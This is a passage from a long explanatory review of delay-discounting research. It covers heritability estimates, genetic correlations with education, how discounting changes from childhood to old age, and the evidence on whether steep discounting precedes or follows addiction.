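### Why twin estimates are so much higher

Estimates of the heritability of discounting range from 30% to 62% in twin studies and from 10% to 12% in genome-wide studies. Geneticists call this kind of gap missing heritability, and it is common. Abraham Palmer, who helped lead both of the large discounting studies, told 23andMe (2017) that twin studies suggest heritabilities of about 40% for personality traits, while SNP estimates are about 5% to 18%.

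Some of the gap is expected because the two methods measure different things. SNP heritability counts only the effects of common variants that the study measured or that reliably accompany measured ones. Twin estimates also include the effects of rare variants, which identical twins share and which may have larger effects. Twin estimates can also be too high. If one variant's effect depends on which others a person carries, identical twins share the whole combination and fraternal twins usually don't, so doubling the difference between the two correlations overstates the genetic part. Parents and friends may also treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, which would look like a genetic effect.

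The twins were also younger. They were adolescents, while the 23andMe customers were adults of many ages, whose lives had more time to diverge, and that can lower heritability. Measurement error is a less convincing explanation for the gap, since it lowers both the twin and the 23andMe estimates. Correcting the 23andMe estimate of 9.85% for a reliability of 0.7 raises it only to about 14%.

The one genome-wide study in children is too imprecise to show whether heritability changes with age. *Genome‐Wide Association Studies of Delay Discounting and Impulsive Personality Traits in Children* (Deng, Elsayed and colleagues, 2025) used data from 5,548 American children who took a 42-question discounting task a year after joining a long-term study of brain development at age 9 or 10. The SNP heritability was 20%, twice the adult figure, but its standard error was 10 percentage points, so the 95%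 interval runs from about zero to 40%. That range includes the adult SNP estimates and the twin estimate of 30% at age 12. No single variant passed the genome-wide threshold.

Many children give erratic answers on this task, so Deng and colleagues kept only those whose answers fit a hyperbola reasonably well. They repeated the calculation with looser and stricter cut-offs, and heritability stayed between 12% and 22%. The choice of cut-off therefore probably doesn't explain the result, but the small sample is still a limitation.

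### Predicting patience from DNA

Each variant has a tiny effect, but researchers can combine many of them into a polygenic score. They multiply the number of copies a person carries of each variant by the effect found for it in a genome-wide study, then add up the results. A person with a high score for discounting carries more of the variants associated with impatience.

Deng and colleagues used the adult results to calculate genetic scores for the children. The discounting score was significantly related to the children's actual discounting, which suggests that some of the same variants matter at both ages, but it explained only about 0.4% of the variation. A child whose score was two standard deviations above average, in roughly the top 2%, would have an expected k only about 20% higher than average. The genetic correlation between children's and adults' discounting, which directly measures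 how much the genetic influences overlap, was modest and not statistically significant. Some variants may matter more at one age than at another, but the sample is too small to tell.

The genetic score barely predicts one person's patience, but it can still reveal patterns in a large group. Thorpe and colleagues calculated it for 66,917 hospital patients of European ancestry and found that it was associated with 212 of the 1,318 diagnoses they compared it with in the patients' medical records. The odds ratio (1 means no association) was 1.14 for tobacco use disorder, 1.10 for type 2 diabetes and 1.09 for obesity. When they controlled for tobacco use disorder, the associations with psychiatric diagnoses disappeared and those with heart, lung and metabolic disease weakened, so smoking may account for much of the pattern.

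The score showed no significant associations among 12,383 patients of African ancestry. This group was smaller, and a score built from one population works less well in another because populations differ in which neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. All the genome-wide results above come from people of European ancestry, and nobody knows how well they apply to other populations.

### Is the genetic signal really about education?

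The genetic correlation (rg) measures how far two traits share genetic influences. It is 1 if the same variants raise both traits in the same proportions, −1 if they raise one and lower the other in the same proportions, and 0 if the influences are unrelated. Thorpe and colleagues estimated it between discounting and 109 other traits, and 73 of the correlations were significant. The strongest was −0.57, with years of education, so variants linked to steeper discounting tend to be linked to less schooling. The correlations with household income (−0.43), intelligence test scores (−0.39) and executive function, the ability to control one's attention and actions (−0.16), were also negative.

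So the genome-wide studies may not have found variants for patience at all. People with more education or a quicker grasp of numbers may understand the questions better, or need $54 today less, and genes that affect education would then show up in a study of discounting. Other results fit this explanation. People with high polygenic scores for discounting were less likely to be short-sighted (odds ratio 0.90), and short sight is more common among people who spent longer in school. *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults* found that a polygenic score for education was also associated with how steeply preadolescents discount. *Predictive validity of delay discounting behavior in adolescence* studied Isen and colleagues' twins and traced the link between discounting and substance use in boys to cognitive ability.

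But a genetic correlation of −0.57 means that only about 32% (0.57 squared) of the genetic variation in discounting overlaps with education. The other two thirds must have some other source.

Thorpe and colleagues tested the objection more directly with GWAS-by-subtraction, a technique that separates out the genetic influences shared by the traits in several genome-wide studies. Using large studies of education, intelligence and executive function, they removed every genetic influence that discounting shared with any of these three traits. They then recalculated the genetic correlations for the remaining genetic influences on discounting.

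| Trait | rg with discounting | rg after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Nonplanning impulsivity | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Tobacco use disorder | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Multisite chronic pain | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Acting without forethought | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 0.33 | not significant |
| Body mass index | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Major depression | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.16 | −0.14 |

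Of the 70 genetic correlations in this analysis, 19 remained significant. The correlation with ADHD did not, and the correlation with tobacco use disorder fell by about two thirds. Much of the genetic link between steep discounting and smoking therefore comes from influences that also affect education and cognition. The correlation with acting without forethought hardly fell, as one would expect if the remaining genetic influences on discounting still reflect something like impatience.

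None of the 11 loci remained genome-wide significant after the subtraction, though seven still showed a weaker signal (P below 5 × 10⁻⁵). Part of this loss is statistical, because removing shared influences also greatly reduces the study's power. So a correlation that is no longer significant, such as the one with ADHD, hasn't necessarily fallen to zero.

The subtraction may also remove too much. Staying in education means giving up earnings and free time now for a reward years later, so patience may lead people to stay longer. Variants that make people patient would then also affect education, and subtracting education would remove part of patience itself. Thorpe and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for the strong overlap. The adjusted figures are therefore better read as a cautious estimate of what is specific to discounting, and the unadjusted ones as an upper limit.

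Parents pass on genes and also provide a home, and parents with more education tend to provide a different kind of home. In a study of unrelated adults, an effect of the home can therefore look like an effect of the genes that usually accompany it. Comparing siblings avoids most of this problem, because chance determines which of a parent's genetic variants each child inherits. Twin studies compare siblings, so their estimates are largely free of this bias, but they can't identify which variants are responsible.

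A genetic correlation also doesn't show which trait causes the other. The same variants could affect discounting and smoking separately, or they could make people more likely to smoke, which then changes how they discount. Thorpe and colleagues think the second route matters little in their sample, because few participants used drugs heavily. Genetic and observed associations can even have opposite signs. People with schizophrenia tend to discount steeply, but the common variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia are weakly associated with patience, so something else probably causes the steep discounting.

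## How does discounting change from childhood to old age?

The average discount rate barely changed among the people who took the MCQ online every three months, but that study lasted only two years. To study changes over a lifetime, most researchers test people of different ages once and compare them. These comparisons suggest that people discount less steeply as they grow from childhood to their mid-teens, and that the average discount rate then changes little through adult life. Their results for old age conflict, and the comparisons are harder to interpret than they seem.

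### What an age comparison mixes together

A study that tests 25-year-olds and 70-year-olds at the same time could find that the older group discounts less even if nobody's patience had changed with age. Any of three differences between the groups could produce this result. They belong to different generations, with different schooling and different experiences of inflation and unemployment. Many 70-year-olds have savings and no rent to pay, so they can wait more easily for a larger sum. The older group may also contain fewer steep discounters, who smoke more and so are probably less likely to live to 70 and volunteer for a study.

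A longitudinal study avoids most of this by comparing the same people's answers over time. But everyone in the study lives through the same years, so if inflation rises and people respond by discounting more, the change looks like an effect of age. Following several generations over the same years helps to separate the effects of age from those of events. Most longitudinal studies of discounting cover a few years of adolescence, though, so what researchers know about adults comes mainly from comparing people of different ages.

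### From childhood to the late teens

Later studies usually start from *Discounting of Delayed Rewards: A Life-Span Comparison* (Green, Fry and Myerson, 1994), in which children, young adults and older adults chose between hypothetical sums now and a fixed larger sum after various delays. Children discounted most steeply and older adults least. A single formula, with different parameter values for each age group, explained more than 94% of the variation in every group's data. This suggests people of different ages have the same kind of discounting curve and differ in how steep it is. But the sample was very small, and three groups can't show where between childhood and old age the change happens.

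*Temporal reward discounting in children, adolescents, and emerging adults* (Scheres, Tontsch and colleagues, 2014) describes a much larger 2009 study by Steinberg and colleagues, in which 935 adolescents and adults made hypothetical choices involving $1,000 and delays of between a day and a year. Those aged 13 and under discounted significantly more steeply than those aged 16 and over, and the 14- and 15-year-olds fell in between. Discounting did not differ significantly among those aged 17 to 30. On this evidence, patience about money grows in early adolescence and levels off at about 16.

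Differences in schooling make the age pattern harder to interpret. *Age and educational track influence adolescent discounting of delayed rewards* (Lee, de Groot and colleagues, 2013) analysed the choices of 622 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 17 between a hypothetical €50 later and a smaller sum now. The pupils came from the two highest tracks of Dutch secondary education, one leading to universities of applied science and the other to research universities. The table shows the average immediate sum that pupils valued as much as the later €50, so a higher figure means more patience.

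| Delay and track | Ages 12–13 | Ages 14–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, lower track | €39.05 | €42.95 | €43.86 |
| One week, higher track | €44.32 | €43.86 | €44.66 |
| One month, lower track | €26.53 | €33.42 | €34.53 |
| One month, higher track | €36.32 | €36.54 | €38.13 |
| Six months, lower track | €14.23 | €17.97 | €18.61 |
| Six months, higher track | €21.48 | €21.52 | €27.47 |

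For delays of a week and a month, age made a significant difference only in the lower track. At a delay of six months, the oldest pupils discounted less than the youngest, and the pattern did not differ significantly between tracks. The higher track may have shown no significant age difference at one week partly because the largest immediate sum on offer was €45, and these pupils were already close to it at 12. That can't explain the result at one month, where they had plenty of room to become more patient.

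Putting the six-month averages into the hyperbolic formula gives rough estimates of k. In the lower track, k falls from about 0.014 at ages 12–13 to 0.009 at 16–17, and in the higher track from about 0.007 to 0.005. So k is about a third lower in pupils four years older, and at any given age it is around one and a half to two times as high in the lower track as in the higher. Pupils are placed in tracks based on tests at the end of primary school, so some of the gap between tracks must already have existed when they were 12. Lee and colleagues left out the lowest track because learning disorders and behavioral problems are common there, so the study probably understates the spread among Dutch adolescents.

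All of these choices were hypothetical, but Scheres and colleagues used a task in which people sat through the delays and kept the money. On each of 40 trials, a participant chose between 2, 4, 6 or 8 cents immediately and 10 cents after a delay of 5 seconds to a minute. Adolescents aged 13 to 17 waited most, with an average area-under-the-curve score of 0.67, against 0.49 for children aged 6 to 12 and 0.56 for undergraduates aged 18 and 19. Willingness to wait peaked at about 14. A straight line through the scores explained about 3% of the variation between people, and a curve that rises and then falls explained 10%.

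This result is easy to over-read because there were only 28 adolescents and the data came from several earlier studies, one of which used no delay longer than 30 seconds. The incentives were also small. In the version with delays of up to a minute, someone who always waited would have earned about $2 more than someone who never did, in exchange for about 17 minutes in front of a screen. That may be worthwhile to a 14-year-old but not to an undergraduate, for whom $2 may mean little. Scheres and colleagues themselves suggest that the adolescents may simply have been more intent on earning as much as possible.

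Discount rates in this task are also far higher than on the MCQ. If discounting is hyperbolic, the scores imply that ten cents lost half its value in roughly 11 seconds for the children, 26 seconds for the adolescents and 15 seconds for the undergraduates. For the average student in Allen and colleagues' sample, a reward took about 110 days to lose half its value. Sitting through a boring delay and imagining a later payment are probably different enough that they need not change with age in the same way.

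The few longitudinal results fit a fall in discounting that is mostly over by the mid-teens, though they seem to conflict with a steady fall. Scheres and colleagues cite a study that tested people every year from 15 to 20, with a one-in-six chance of real payment, and found no change in discounting. The IMAGEN cohort, a large European study of adolescents, found no average change between 14 and 22. The retest study of 16- and 18-year-olds found a modest fall over two years. None of these studies began before 14, and the cross-sectional comparisons put most of the change earlier. A large study that follows children from about 8 to 16 would settle the matter.

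### Through adult life

*Aging and Economic Preferences* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 125 estimates of the relationship between adult age and discounting, covering 115,496 people. The average correlation was −0.04 (95% interval −0.07 to −0.01), so older adults discounted very slightly less. This is statistically significant mainly because the sample is so large. The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter, and the estimate fell within their preset limit of 0.1 in either direction.

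For two equally large groups, one young and one old, a correlation of −0.04 between age group and ln k corresponds to an effect size d of about 0.08. With a standard deviation of 1.5 for ln k, the older group's k would be about 11% lower. Even at the conventional limit of 0.1, it would be about 26% lower. Two adults of the same age can easily differ tenfold in k, so the average k changes much less over decades of adult life than k varies between individuals.

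The 1994 study's result corresponds to a correlation of −0.72 between age and discounting among adults. The second study, published in 2002, tested the Tsimane' people of the Bolivian rain forest and found a correlation of +0.30, meaning that older people discounted more. Bagaïni and colleagues tracked the average with a cumulative meta-analysis, which recalculates it each time new studies appear. The average settled near zero, and the small negative correlation became statistically significant only recently. Researchers call this pattern of an extreme first result followed by contradictory ones the Proteus phenomenon. *Temporal Discounting Across Adulthood* (Seaman, Abiodun and colleagues, 2022), an earlier meta-analysis, also found a small negative effect, but it was not significant.

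Age could still affect discounting even though the average correlation is near zero. The individual estimates differ from one another about four times as much as chance alone would produce, so age probably does matter in some groups or on some tasks. Online studies, for instance, showed a clearer fall in discounting with age than laboratory studies did. A correlation also measures only a straight-line trend, so if discounting fell until 45 and then rose again, the two halves could cancel out. Such a U-shape would be nearly impossible to detect in these data, because many studies compare only young adults with old ones, and where a study also had a middle group, Bagaïni and colleagues left it out of the calculation.

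*Age Effects on Delay Discounting across the Lifespan*, a 2023 meta-analysis, combined 178 estimates from 105 articles, covering ages 6.7 to 83.1. It found that discounting falls slightly with age on average (Fisher's z = −0.059, practically the same as a correlation at this size), but further analysis suggested a U-shape, with discounting falling and then rising again. The fall is unsurprising because the sample includes children. The claim that discounting rises later in life is more interesting, but the individual studies behind it are small.

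- Read and Read (2004), in *Time discounting over the lifespan*, tested 123 people aged 19 to 89. The oldest discounted most and the middle-aged least.
- Lu, Lu and Lu (2022), in *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting*, found a U-shape in 242 Chinese participants.
- Göllner, Ballhausen and colleagues (2018), in *Delay of Gratification, Delay Discounting and their Associations with Age*, gave the MCQ to 96 Swiss people aged 9 to 101 and found the steepest discounting in children and the old.

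Keidel and colleagues list other studies that found older adults to be more patient than younger ones, or no different. One study they review found that discount rates were lowest between ages 41 and 50.

Göllner and colleagues compared five age groups of about 19 people each. With groups that small, a difference between two of them has to reach roughly 0.65 standard deviations, a 2.6-fold difference in k, to be significant. Only the difference between the middle-aged and oldest groups was. The same people also played a board game with real temptations, such as one snack now or two snacks two hours later, and 8 Swiss francs now or 10 in a month. The age groups did not differ on that test, so the U-shape found on the questionnaire did not appear in behavior.

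### Memory and old age

Studies of older adults may disagree partly because their averages combine people whose minds work much as they did at 50 with people whose memory is failing. Keidel and colleagues suggest that declarative memory, the memory for facts and events that a person can put into words, may help explain the differences. They cite research in which older adults who were better at recalling events and naming members of a category discounted less, while scores on two tests of executive function were unrelated to discounting. People with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking beyond what is normal for their age but short of dementia, discounted more steeply than healthy people of similar age.

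Memory decline could plausibly increase discounting late in life. People who struggle to recall past experiences may also find it hard to picture future ones, and people who picture future events vividly tend to discount less. But Göllner and colleagues measured how well people could imagine future events and found no significant relationship with discounting. Their sample was small, and like many studies of ageing, theirs excluded anyone with cognitive impairment. That makes sense for describing healthy ageing, but it means published averages may overstate how patient 80-year-olds are as a whole.

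The effect of age also seems to depend on the kind of reward. In *Older Age Is Associated With Temporal Discounting of Time Use*, Shavit, Anderson and Carstensen (2023) let 120 people aged 22 to 96 choose between replacing five minutes of a boring laboratory task with an emotionally meaningful version that day and replacing a longer stretch at their next visit, six months later. Older people were less willing than younger ones to wait for the longer stretch. Age made no difference when the same people made similar choices about money. The study was published as a conference abstract without effect sizes, so the size of the age difference is unclear.

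It fits an earlier result from *Adult age differences in decision making across domains* (Seaman, Gorlick and colleagues, 2016), in which 92 healthy adults aged 22 to 83 completed tasks with hypothetical money, social rewards and health rewards. Older people discounted the social and health rewards more than younger people did. Most studies of ageing and discounting use only money, so the near-zero average effect of age in the meta-analyses may not apply to the rewards that older people care about most.

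### Which explanations fit?

**Self-control**, the ability to hold back an impulse and keep a goal in view, keeps developing through childhood and adolescence, which fits the fall in discounting up to about age 16. It fits the waiting task badly, because impulse control keeps improving into adulthood, so the undergraduates should have waited longer than the 14-year-olds, but they didn't. It also explains little about ageing, since discounting in older adults was related to memory and not to executive function. *The neurodevelopment of delay discounting for monetary rewards in pre-adolescent children* suggests that children may also discount steeply because a given delay feels longer to them than to adults.

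The pooled adult data show nothing close to the fall in k that would follow if a year felt shorter in proportion to the life already lived. A year would then feel half as long at 40 as at 20, and k would fall by half between those ages and by more than two thirds between 20 and 70. Perceived time may still matter in childhood, when people have little experience of long delays.

**A shorter remaining life.** Having less time left might make it sensible for older people to take rewards sooner, but the risk of dying before the money arrives matters little over the delays researchers typically use. An American of 80 has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of dying within a year. A student with a halving delay of 110 days already treats money a year away as having lost more than three quarters of its value, so adding a 5% risk would barely change the choice. The risk would matter only over very long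 delays. *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting* (Lu and Loeckenhoff, 2024) used delays of up to ten years with 461 Americans aged 18 to 96, and k still fell with age.

Socioemotional selectivity theory predicts that people who feel their time is short turn from preparing for the future to what is emotionally meaningful now. This accounts well for the difference between time and money in Shavit and colleagues' study, because a person can save today's $50 for next month or leave it to a grandchild but can't save an enjoyable afternoon. The evidence on the proposed mechanism is mixed, though. Göllner and colleagues found that people who generally think more about the future discount less, while Lu, Lu and Lu found that this outlook was unrelated to age or discounting.

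**Connection to one's future self.** People who feel they will be much the same person in ten years might care more about what that person receives, and older people report feeling more connected to their future selves. Lu and Loeckenhoff tested whether this explained why older people in their sample discounted less, and found that it didn't. How quickly people's sense of connection faded as they looked further ahead was not significantly related to how steeply they discounted money, and the age difference in discounting remained after they controlled for this fading.

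*Age-Related Differences in Delay Discounting* (Wan, Myerson and colleagues, 2024) compared people aged 35 to 50 with people aged 65 to 80. The two age groups discounted alike among people with household incomes above $80,000, but the younger group discounted more steeply among people with incomes below $50,000. Both the MCQ and an adjusting-amount task gave this result. Wan and colleagues argue that the stress of scarcity steepens discounting, and that older people's greater emotional stability protects them from it. The age difference in the lower-income groups disappeared when the researchers controlled for distress.

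This explanation best accounts for the disagreement among adult studies, because samples with more low-income people would show a larger fall in discounting with age than samples of better-off people. The role of distress is less certain, because stress induced in a laboratory doesn't reliably change discounting, although years of money worries may have a different effect. Age also affects how well people can live on the same income. A retired couple with a paid-off house and a regular pension can live on $50,000 a year, while a 40-year-old with children and the same income may not know whether next month's wages will cover the rent. In that case, the younger group's choices would reflect a greater need for cash as well as less patience.

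**Falling dopamine.** The brain's dopamine system declines with age. Some researchers argue that this weakens the pull of rewards in general, including immediate ones, which would make older people more patient. This is one of the theories predicting that discounting falls with age, which make up more than half of those Bagaïni and colleagues considered for time preference. They doubt that a correlation of −0.04 between age and discounting gives any of these theories much support. If dopamine function directly set a person's discount rate, several decades of decline ought to have shifted k by more than a tenth. Either the link is weak, or other changes push in the opposite direction and largely cancel its effect.

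## Do people with addictions discount more steeply, and which comes first?

Addictive drugs also act on the dopamine system, and much more abruptly than ageing does. On average, people addicted to these drugs or to gambling discount delayed money more steeply than other people. Impatient people may be more likely to become addicted, addiction may make people impatient, or something else may cause both.

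### How large the difference is

*Delayed reward discounting and addictive behavior* (MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues, 2011) pooled 57 comparisons between people with an addictive behavior and controls. Every comparison used money as the reward, with either the MCQ or another task with many choices. The average d was 0.61 in studies of people with clinically significant addictions and 0.45 in studies of people who smoked, drank or gambled heavily but would not necessarily receive a diagnosis.

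With a standard deviation of 1.5 for ln k, a d of 0.61 means that k is e^(0.61 × 1.5), or about 2.5, times as high for the typical person with an addiction as for the typical control. If a delay of 110 days halves the value of money for the typical control, as it did for Allen and colleagues' average student, a delay of about 44 days does so for the typical person with an addiction. The groups still overlap a great deal. A random person from the addicted group discounts more steeply than a random control about 67% of the time, and about 27% of controls discount more steeply than the typical person with an addiction.

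The table gives MacKillop and colleagues' clinical results by type of addiction, with the ratios and overlaps that follow from the uncorrected d.

| Addiction | Comparisons | d | d corrected for missing studies | Ratio of discount rates | Controls steeper than the typical addicted person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 9 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 2.1 | 31% |
| Tobacco | 11 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.4 | 28% |
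| Opiates | 3 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 22% |
| Gambling | 6 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 3.3 | 21% |
| Stimulants | 6 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 3.7 | 19% |
| All clinical groups | 45 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 2.5 | 27% |

The correction adjusts for publication bias. Small studies that find no difference are less likely to be published, which leaves a gap on one side of a plot of each study's result against its precision. The method estimates how many studies are missing and adds estimated results for them. For all clinical groups together, this lowers the ratio of discount rates from 2.5 to about 2. The ranking of addictions is uncertain because the differences between them were not statistically significant and some rows have very few comparisons. The last row also includes nine comparisons of people with mixed addictions and the only study of cannabis dependence, which found a nonsignificant d of 0.20.

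MacKillop and colleagues left seven other comparisons out of the main analysis. These came from surveys that measured discounting with one to three questions, and their average d was 0.13. Including them lowers the overall d from 0.58 to 0.15 because the surveys were so large. One online survey of almost 43,000 people supplied three of the seven comparisons. MacKillop and colleagues argue that such short measures are too imprecise. Imprecision is surely part of the reason for the low d, but noise multiplies d by the square root of a test's reliability, so it could explain the whole drop from 0.58 to 0.13 only if the short measures were about a twentieth as reliable as the long ones.

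A likelier explanation is that the surveys also compared milder groups. One survey compared daily drinkers with everyone who drank less often, and most daily drinkers are not addicted. The difference in discounting is therefore probably moderate between diagnosed patients and controls, and small between heavier and lighter users in the general population.

The same contrast appears in *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions* (2021), a meta-analysis of 78 studies of addictions that involve no drug. Problem gamblers discounted more steeply than controls, with a d of 0.82 across 28 comparisons. A d of that size between two equally large groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38. But in 25 studies that correlated discounting with gambling severity, the average correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Group comparisons make the link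 look stronger because they leave out the many people between problem gamblers and those who hardly gamble, while eight of the 25 correlational studies make it look weaker because they included only people with gambling problems.

For internet gaming disorder, d was 0.89, though a single study accounts for much of it. The paper gives d without that study as 0.53, 0.59 and 0.68 in different places. For heavy internet and smartphone use, d was 0.16 and not significant.

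People with gambling problems discount more steeply than other people, by about as much as people addicted to stimulants do. Gambling puts no drug in the body, so chemical damage to the brain is probably not the only cause of steep discounting in addiction. A gambling problem could still change how steeply a person discounts in other ways, for instance by leaving them short of cash.

### Three explanations

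Steep discounting might lead people to use drugs. A cigarette gives pleasure within seconds, but most of its harm comes decades later, so someone with a high k gives that harm little weight. A hyperbolic curve would also help explain relapse. MacKillop and colleagues describe people who vow every morning never to use the drug again, then use it when the opportunity comes. This is the preference reversal described earlier, in which people come to prefer a smaller reward to a larger, later one as the smaller one gets close.

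Drug use might instead steepen discounting, either by changing the brain or by teaching a person to expect immediate rewards. If so, experience could greatly change a brain's patience after the brain has matured.

The remaining possibility is that something else, such as genes, poverty or a parent's addiction, produces both steep discounting and drug use. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they predict different things. If steep discounting comes first, it should be present before a person's first cigarette. If drugs cause it, discounting should get steeper with use and perhaps shallower after people stop. If both have a shared cause, the link between them should shrink when researchers take that cause into account.

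### Following adolescents before they start

The largest study of smoking that began before most participants had smoked is *Trajectories of delay discounting and smoking from adolescence to young adulthood* (Dali, Poulton and colleagues, 2025). It used data from 1,668 young people in the IMAGEN cohort in France, Ireland, England and Germany, who took the MCQ and answered questions about smoking at about 14, 16, 18 and 22. Between 14 and 22, the share who had never smoked fell from 75% to 24%, and the share who smoked daily rose from 2% to 20%.

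Steeper discounting predicted starting to smoke. Each one-unit rise in ln k, meaning a k about 2.7 times as high, was associated with a 7% higher rate of moving from never smoking to occasional smoking (hazard ratio 1.07, 95% interval 1.02 to 1.12). For a rise of one standard deviation (1.5 units), the hazard ratio is 1.07^1.5, or about 1.11.

The effect is small. In Dali and colleagues' model, 68% of people who had never smoked would smoke at least occasionally within eight years. Applying the hazard ratio gives about 72% for people who discount one standard deviation more steeply than average and 64% for people who discount one standard deviation less steeply, even though the two groups' discount rates differ about twentyfold.

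Discounting did not significantly predict the move from occasional to daily smoking, and Dali and colleagues conclude that it matters mainly for starting to smoke. Their figures don't support that contrast very well. The hazard ratio for daily smoking was 1.09, slightly higher than for starting, but fewer people became daily smokers, so the interval was wider and just included 1 (0.99 to 1.21). The effect may well be equally small at both stages.

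A second analysis tracked how many days in the past month people had smoked. Those who discounted more steeply at 14 increased their smoking more over the following years, as did those whose discounting rose over time. Neither how much people smoked at the start nor how fast their smoking grew predicted a change in discounting. Both estimates were imprecise, but they were negative, so there was no hint that smoking made people less patient.

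The average discount rate did not change significantly between ages 14 and 22, even though the share of daily smokers rose tenfold. Results from other long studies are mixed. *Longitudinal Associations Among Socioeconomic Status, Delay Discounting, and Substance Use in Adolescence* describes two. In one, which followed people aged 9 to 23 for ten years, discounting fell through adolescence and levelled off towards the end. In the other, which followed 13- to 15-year-olds for six years, discounting was stable.

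An earlier six-year American study of 947 adolescents reached similar conclusions about smoking to those of Dali and colleagues. *Time-discounting and tobacco smoking*, a systematic review, reports that in that study a rise of one standard deviation in discounting went with 11% higher odds of starting to smoke, almost the same as the IMAGEN figure. Dali and colleagues add that smoking did not affect discounting in that study either, and that steep discounters were more likely to smoke but did not take it up faster than other smokers. The review also describes a Japanese panel of 10,638 people, in which each standard deviation of higher discounting went with a 4.5-percentage-point higher chance of becoming a smoker and about 1.5 more cigarettes a day.

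Studies of drinking mostly point the same way. Fernie, Peeters and colleagues (2013), in *Multiple behavioural impulsivity tasks predict prospective alcohol involvement in adolescents*, tested 287 pupils in north-west England every six months for two years, starting at age 12 or 13. Discounting predicted drinking six months later at three of the four intervals, after controlling for how much the pupils already drank. Drinking never predicted later discounting, though the researchers had expected effects in both directions. Their statistical model fitted the discounting data slightly less well than researchers usually require. Tests of risk-taking and of stopping an action also predicted drinking in the same way, so the result is not specific to patience.

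*Associations of delay discounting and drinking trajectories from ages 14 to 22* (2022) used IMAGEN data from 2,220 adolescents. Those who discounted steeply at 14 increased their drinking more over the next eight years, and moderate drinking did not change discounting. Many of the same people supplied the smoking data, so this is not independent confirmation. In contrast, *Value-based decision-making predicts alcohol use and related problems in young men* summarises a German project in which men who discounted more steeply at 18 drank more at that age, but their discounting did not predict how their drinking changed by 19.

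In these studies, people who later took up smoking or drinking already discounted more steeply, but the difference is too small to explain the whole gap between addicted people and controls. For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, the natural logarithm of the odds ratio per standard deviation is roughly the d between people who take up a habit and those who don't, so an odds ratio of 1.11 corresponds to a d of about 0.1. Adding a similar effect for the move to daily smoking gives perhaps 0.2, about half the corrected d of 0.43 for tobacco. Some of the rest could arise if patient smokers quit more often, leaving steeper discounters among those who still smoke.

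Drug effects could also account for part of the gap, because the longitudinal studies included little heavy use. Most of the daily smokers in IMAGEN smoked fewer than ten cigarettes a day, and the average score on a test of nicotine dependence was below 1 out of 10 even at age 22. These results are weak evidence of how ten years of heavy drinking or cocaine use would affect discounting.

### Could something else cause both?

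Steep discounting can precede drug use without causing it. At 14, it could be a sign of a difficult childhood that would lead to smoking anyway. The genetic studies suggest some shared causes, since much of the genetic link between discounting and smoking also involves education and cognition.

Family history points the same way. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of environmental disadvantage* pooled four studies that compared young people whose parents did or did not have a history of substance use disorder. Those with affected parents discounted more steeply, with a d of 0.32 (interval 0.18 to 0.46). That is about half the gap between addicted people and controls, even though these young people were selected for their parents' substance use and not their own. Genes and home life could both contribute, and this comparison can't separate them.

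Some of the link remains when researchers control for shared genes. *Time-discounting and tobacco smoking* describes a twin study in which 14-year-olds who preferred the immediate reward were more likely to smoke, independently of genetic factors. There was no such association at age 12, but so few children smoke at that age that an association would be hard to detect.

Low income might also explain the link, because someone with little money may need cash today and may also live where more people smoke and drink. Pinger, Skirke and colleagues (2024), in *Delay discounting of rewards and losses, alcohol use*, describe the association between problem drinking and discounting as modest but consistent, and raise socioeconomic status as a possible confounder. The Boston study of tax filers makes a sudden loss of income an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out effects of growing up poor.

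### What drugs do to patience

A single dose of alcohol seems to have little effect on discounting. *Value-based decision-making predicts alcohol use and related problems in young men* cites an earlier experiment in which raising 18-year-old men's blood alcohol level to 0.08% did not change their discounting. *Drinking status but not acute alcohol consumption influences delay discounting* found that heavier drinkers discounted all rewards more steeply than lighter drinkers, but that drinking alcohol in the experiment made no difference. If heavy drinking steepens discounting at all, it probably does so over months or years.

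Researchers can't ethically assign people to take cocaine for weeks, but they can do this with rats. The rats choose between a lever that delivers a little food immediately and one that delivers more food after a delay, usually of a minute or less. The researchers then compare the choices of rats that have had cocaine with those of rats that haven't.

In *Cocaine Exposure Causes Long-Term Increases in Impulsive Choice*, rats received a daily injection of cocaine or salt water for 14 days. Three months later, the rats that had received cocaine chose one pellet now over four later more often than the others. In *Self-administered cocaine causes long-lasting increases in impulsive choice*, Mendez, Simon and colleagues (2010) found a lasting increase in rats that had given themselves the drug, which is closer to what human users do. They suggest that cocaine's long-term effects on the brain may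 partly explain why human users discount steeply.

Other experiments found small effects or none. In *Prior cocaine self-administration impairs attention signals in anterior cingulate cortex*, rats with a history of cocaine use were slightly more sensitive to delays (d = 0.26). In *Impulsive Rats Exhibit Blunted Dopamine Release Dynamics during a Delay Discounting Task*, rats that had taken cocaine in 14 sessions discounted no differently from controls, though the experiment had only about 14 animals and could have missed a moderate effect.

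The disagreement may arise because the effect depends on how patient the animal was to begin with. In *Cocaine Self-Administration Increases Impulsive Decision-Making in Low-Impulsive Rats*, Shen, Ma and colleagues (2025) sorted male rats by how often they waited 60 seconds for the larger reward into patient (at least 70% of the time), middle, and impatient (less than 30%) groups. The rats could then press a lever for cocaine for three hours a day, five days a week, for five weeks. Afterwards, the patient rats chose the immediate food more often than before, while the choices of the middle and impatient groups did not change.

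Animals chosen for their extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when tested again, even if nothing has happened to them in between. That could explain the change in the patient rats, but patient rats that had pressed a lever for sugar water instead of cocaine did not change. This is weak evidence against that explanation because the sugar group had only 13 rats in all. The impatient rats had little room to become more impatient on this test, which could hide an effect of cocaine on them.

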